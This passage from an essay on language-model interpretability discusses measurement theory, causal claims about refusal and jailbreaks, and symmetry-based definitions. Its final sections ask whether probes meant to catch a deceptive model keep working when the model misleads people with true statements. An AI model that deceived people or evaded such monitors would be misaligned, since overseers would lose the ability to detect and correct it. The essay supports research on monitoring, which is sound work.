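Correlations between methods are not enough either, because they are poor at detecting uneven spacing. Suppose one method scores five items from 1 to 5 and another gives the squares of those scores. The correlation is 0.98, even though the items are evenly spaced on the first scale and the last gap is three times the first on the second. We need psychometric checks to test whether a probe measures size rather than weight, and the axioms to test whether the gaps between its scores are meaningful.

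### Whose concept?

So far we have assumed that there is one human structure for the model to preserve. That is nearly true of the sizes of animals, but not of danger or fairness. Suppose that three people rank animals from most to least dangerous as follows:

- mosquito, dog, shark
- dog, shark, mosquito
- shark, mosquito, dog

Each person's ranking is transitive, but two of the three people put the mosquito above the dog, two put the dog above the shark, and two put the shark above the mosquito. The majority's comparisons form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers preserves them. Averaging the ratings would avoid the cycle, but it assumes that everyone's ratings have the same spacing.

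We could instead require the model to preserve only the comparisons on which everyone agrees. This gives a partial order, like the one for hierarchies, but in this example it would contain no comparisons. It is usually better to compare the model with each person separately, or with groups of people who mean the same thing. One person may rank animals by how many people they kill each year, and another by how likely a single encounter is to be fatal. A model trained on text from both people could have a direction for each ranking, but a single probe fitted to average ratings might find neither.

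Disagreement among people also limits how closely any ranking can match their judgments. If nine people in ten order each pair of animals the same way, two randomly chosen people agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), and no ranking can agree with people more than 90% of the time on average. So if a model matches individual people on 85% of pairs, we should compare that with the maximum of 90%, not 100%.

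We can keep measurement theory despite this challenge, because it already requires us to say which comparisons we want to preserve. But the challenge counts against claims that a model represents "the human concept" of danger when the evidence is an average over people who disagree.

### Causal questions

Causal inference may offer a better language than measurement theory. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that every claim about a model's internals should specify an *estimand* (the quantity that would answer the question), an *intervention class* (the changes we are allowed to make to the model) and an *equivalence class* (the hypotheses we can't tell apart with our evidence).

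They follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting questions into three rungs, and illustrate the rungs with a model's refusal of harmful requests. In this example, y is whether the model refuses, and h is an activation.

| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does h help us predict y? | We can decode refusal from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
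| Intervention | Does setting h to a new value change how often the model refuses? | Changing h changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | A jailbreak succeeded on this prompt. Which change to h would have made the model refuse? | This change would have worked in this case | It would work on other prompts |

Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allows. This figure depends on how one interprets words like "encodes". They treat such words as potentially counterfactual but accept that they may just be a convention of the field.

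For neural networks, they seem too pessimistic in regarding counterfactual claims as mostly impossible to verify at present. We can rerun the same prompt with the same weights and random seed and change one activation, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. The hard part is deciding which change amounts to the model recognising that the request is harmful and nothing else, which depends on how the model represents harm.

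Causal inference and measurement theory agree most closely on the equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues hold that the evidence identifies a quantity only up to such a class. The quantity must be the same for every hypothesis in the class, just as a meaningful claim must keep its truth value under every admissible transformation. They add that the class depends on what we can do to the system. A magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, so we need a magnet to tell them apart. They also suggest that the precision needed depends on the task. For example, knowing activations up to an invertible linear change is enough to classify inputs, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating individual coordinates.

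Causal inference can't replace measurement theory, because we have to define the variables before we can ask a causal question. "What would happen if the model represented the cat as twice as large?" has a definite answer only if ratios between the model's representations of size are meaningful. If those representations preserve only order, we can ask what would happen if the cat came between the horse and the elephant, but "twice as large" doesn't specify an intervention. Measurement theory can't establish whether the model uses the order its representations preserve.

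### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, start from transformations instead of causes. They propose four conditions for a model to be interpretable to a particular person:

- *Inference equivariance*: the person can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the person's terms and then predicting gives the same result as running the model and then translating its output.
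- *Information invariance*: the model keeps only the information it needs for the task.
- *Concept-closure invariance*: the model's concepts apply to the same objects as the person's. Translating "black" as "noir" passes this test, because the two words describe the same things.
- *Structural invariance*: the model computes its outputs in a way the person can reason about.

The first condition has the same form as a homomorphism. Checking it directly is impractical, because even at 10 by 10 pixels there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images, about 10³⁰, so the second condition requires compressing the input first.

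The fourth makes interpretability relative to a person. Suppose a model tends to answer yes when exactly one of two conditions, x₁ and x₂, holds. A student who can think only in weighted sums can't predict this, because no weighted sum is high for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but low for (0, 0) and (1, 1). A researcher who can also think about thresholds could predict it with x₁ + x₂ − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 for the first two inputs and 0 for the others.

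These conditions are stricter than we need in one way and looser in another. They rule out any model that gets from concepts to outputs through an arbitrary neural network, so a language model could represent size perfectly and still fail. But the third condition requires only that concepts cover the same objects. Two people who call the same animals "large" would satisfy it even if they ranked those animals in opposite orders. That is a nominal standard, weaker than the ordinal one Barbiero proposed with other colleagues for size scores.

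Joshi and colleagues object that if we look only for symmetries that people find natural, we could overlook other structure that affects a model's behaviour. The objection applies equally to measurement theory if we test only human relations. This is a real risk, because the sparse autoencoders that missed the spelling hierarchy had a different but sensible hierarchy.

### Do we need to talk about representation?

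An engineer might reply that none of this matters if the method works. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues took a similar view in a December 2025 essay. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose test tasks on which success would help with an ultimate goal, such as catching a deceptive model, and judge methods by how well they do on those tasks. On this view, researchers don't need to settle whether a direction "really" represents deception. The approach has merit because the internal measures that researchers often optimise, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, are weak evidence of whether its features are useful.

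Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, gives a philosophical reason to stop asking what representation is. Writing about neuroscience, Richmond argues that we call part of a system a representation so that we can use the structure of something else to model how the system works. For example, the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculations, contains a pin that slides in a slot. Researchers understand this part by treating it as the moon's uneven motion across the sky, and they can do so without settling whether it represents the moon in some deeper sense. Richmond calls this approach methodological nominalism.

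Richmond's view gives a relaxed account of error. Suppose that a size ordering predicts a model's answers about every animal except the ant. On this view, saying that the model misrepresents the ant marks the ant as a departure from the pattern we want to explain. If the departure is interesting, we should include it in the explanation. Harding would also want evidence that correcting the ant's activation improves the model's answers. In practice, both would want to run that experiment, because it shows whether the size ordering is a good model of what the network does.

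On Richmond's view, representational explanations succeed or fail by the accuracy of the causal models they provide, so the standard of evidence is no lower. If we describe a network in terms of sizes and their ratios, something in the network has to behave as those ratios do. We can drop the question of what representation ultimately is, but we still have to ask which relations the activations preserve and whether later layers use them.

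### When does success carry over?

The harder question for the pragmatic approach is how well success on a test task predicts success under other conditions. Joshi and colleagues cite several failures, including edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question and probes that don't work on new kinds of text.

We can expect success to carry over to new conditions when every plausible hypothesis that fits the test results also predicts success there. Consider the dishonesty probe that had actually found falsehood. In the tests, 95% of dishonest answers and 5% of honest answers are false, so the probe is right 95% of the time. That result fits both the hypothesis that the probe detects dishonesty with occasional mistakes and the hypothesis that it detects falsehood. Suppose the model later misleads people mostly with true statements, so that only 40% of its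 dishonest answers are false. The probe will still catch nearly all the dishonest answers if it detects dishonesty, but only 40% of them if it detects falsehood. Testing it on a few dozen misleading but true answers would help us choose between the hypotheses, while more tests of the same kind as before wouldn't.

A pragmatist can run that test without using the word "represents", and can keep checking the probe on samples from the new conditions. This may be enough for a monitor that flags answers for people to read. But such checks don't work when we can't sample the conditions in advance, as with a more capable model's first serious attempt at deception. We then have to extrapolate from what we know about how the model works. The claims about structure, use and uniqueness matter because they rule out hypotheses under which that extrapolation would fail.

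Joshi and colleagues argue that identifiability theorems make such failures predictable, since we know from them which assumptions to check. This is an advantage over having only a record of success, but some of those assumptions are hard to check. For example, the theorem for sparse shift autoencoders requires activations to be a linear function of the concepts. Confirming that this still holds on unfamiliar text could be as hard as confirming that the probe still works.
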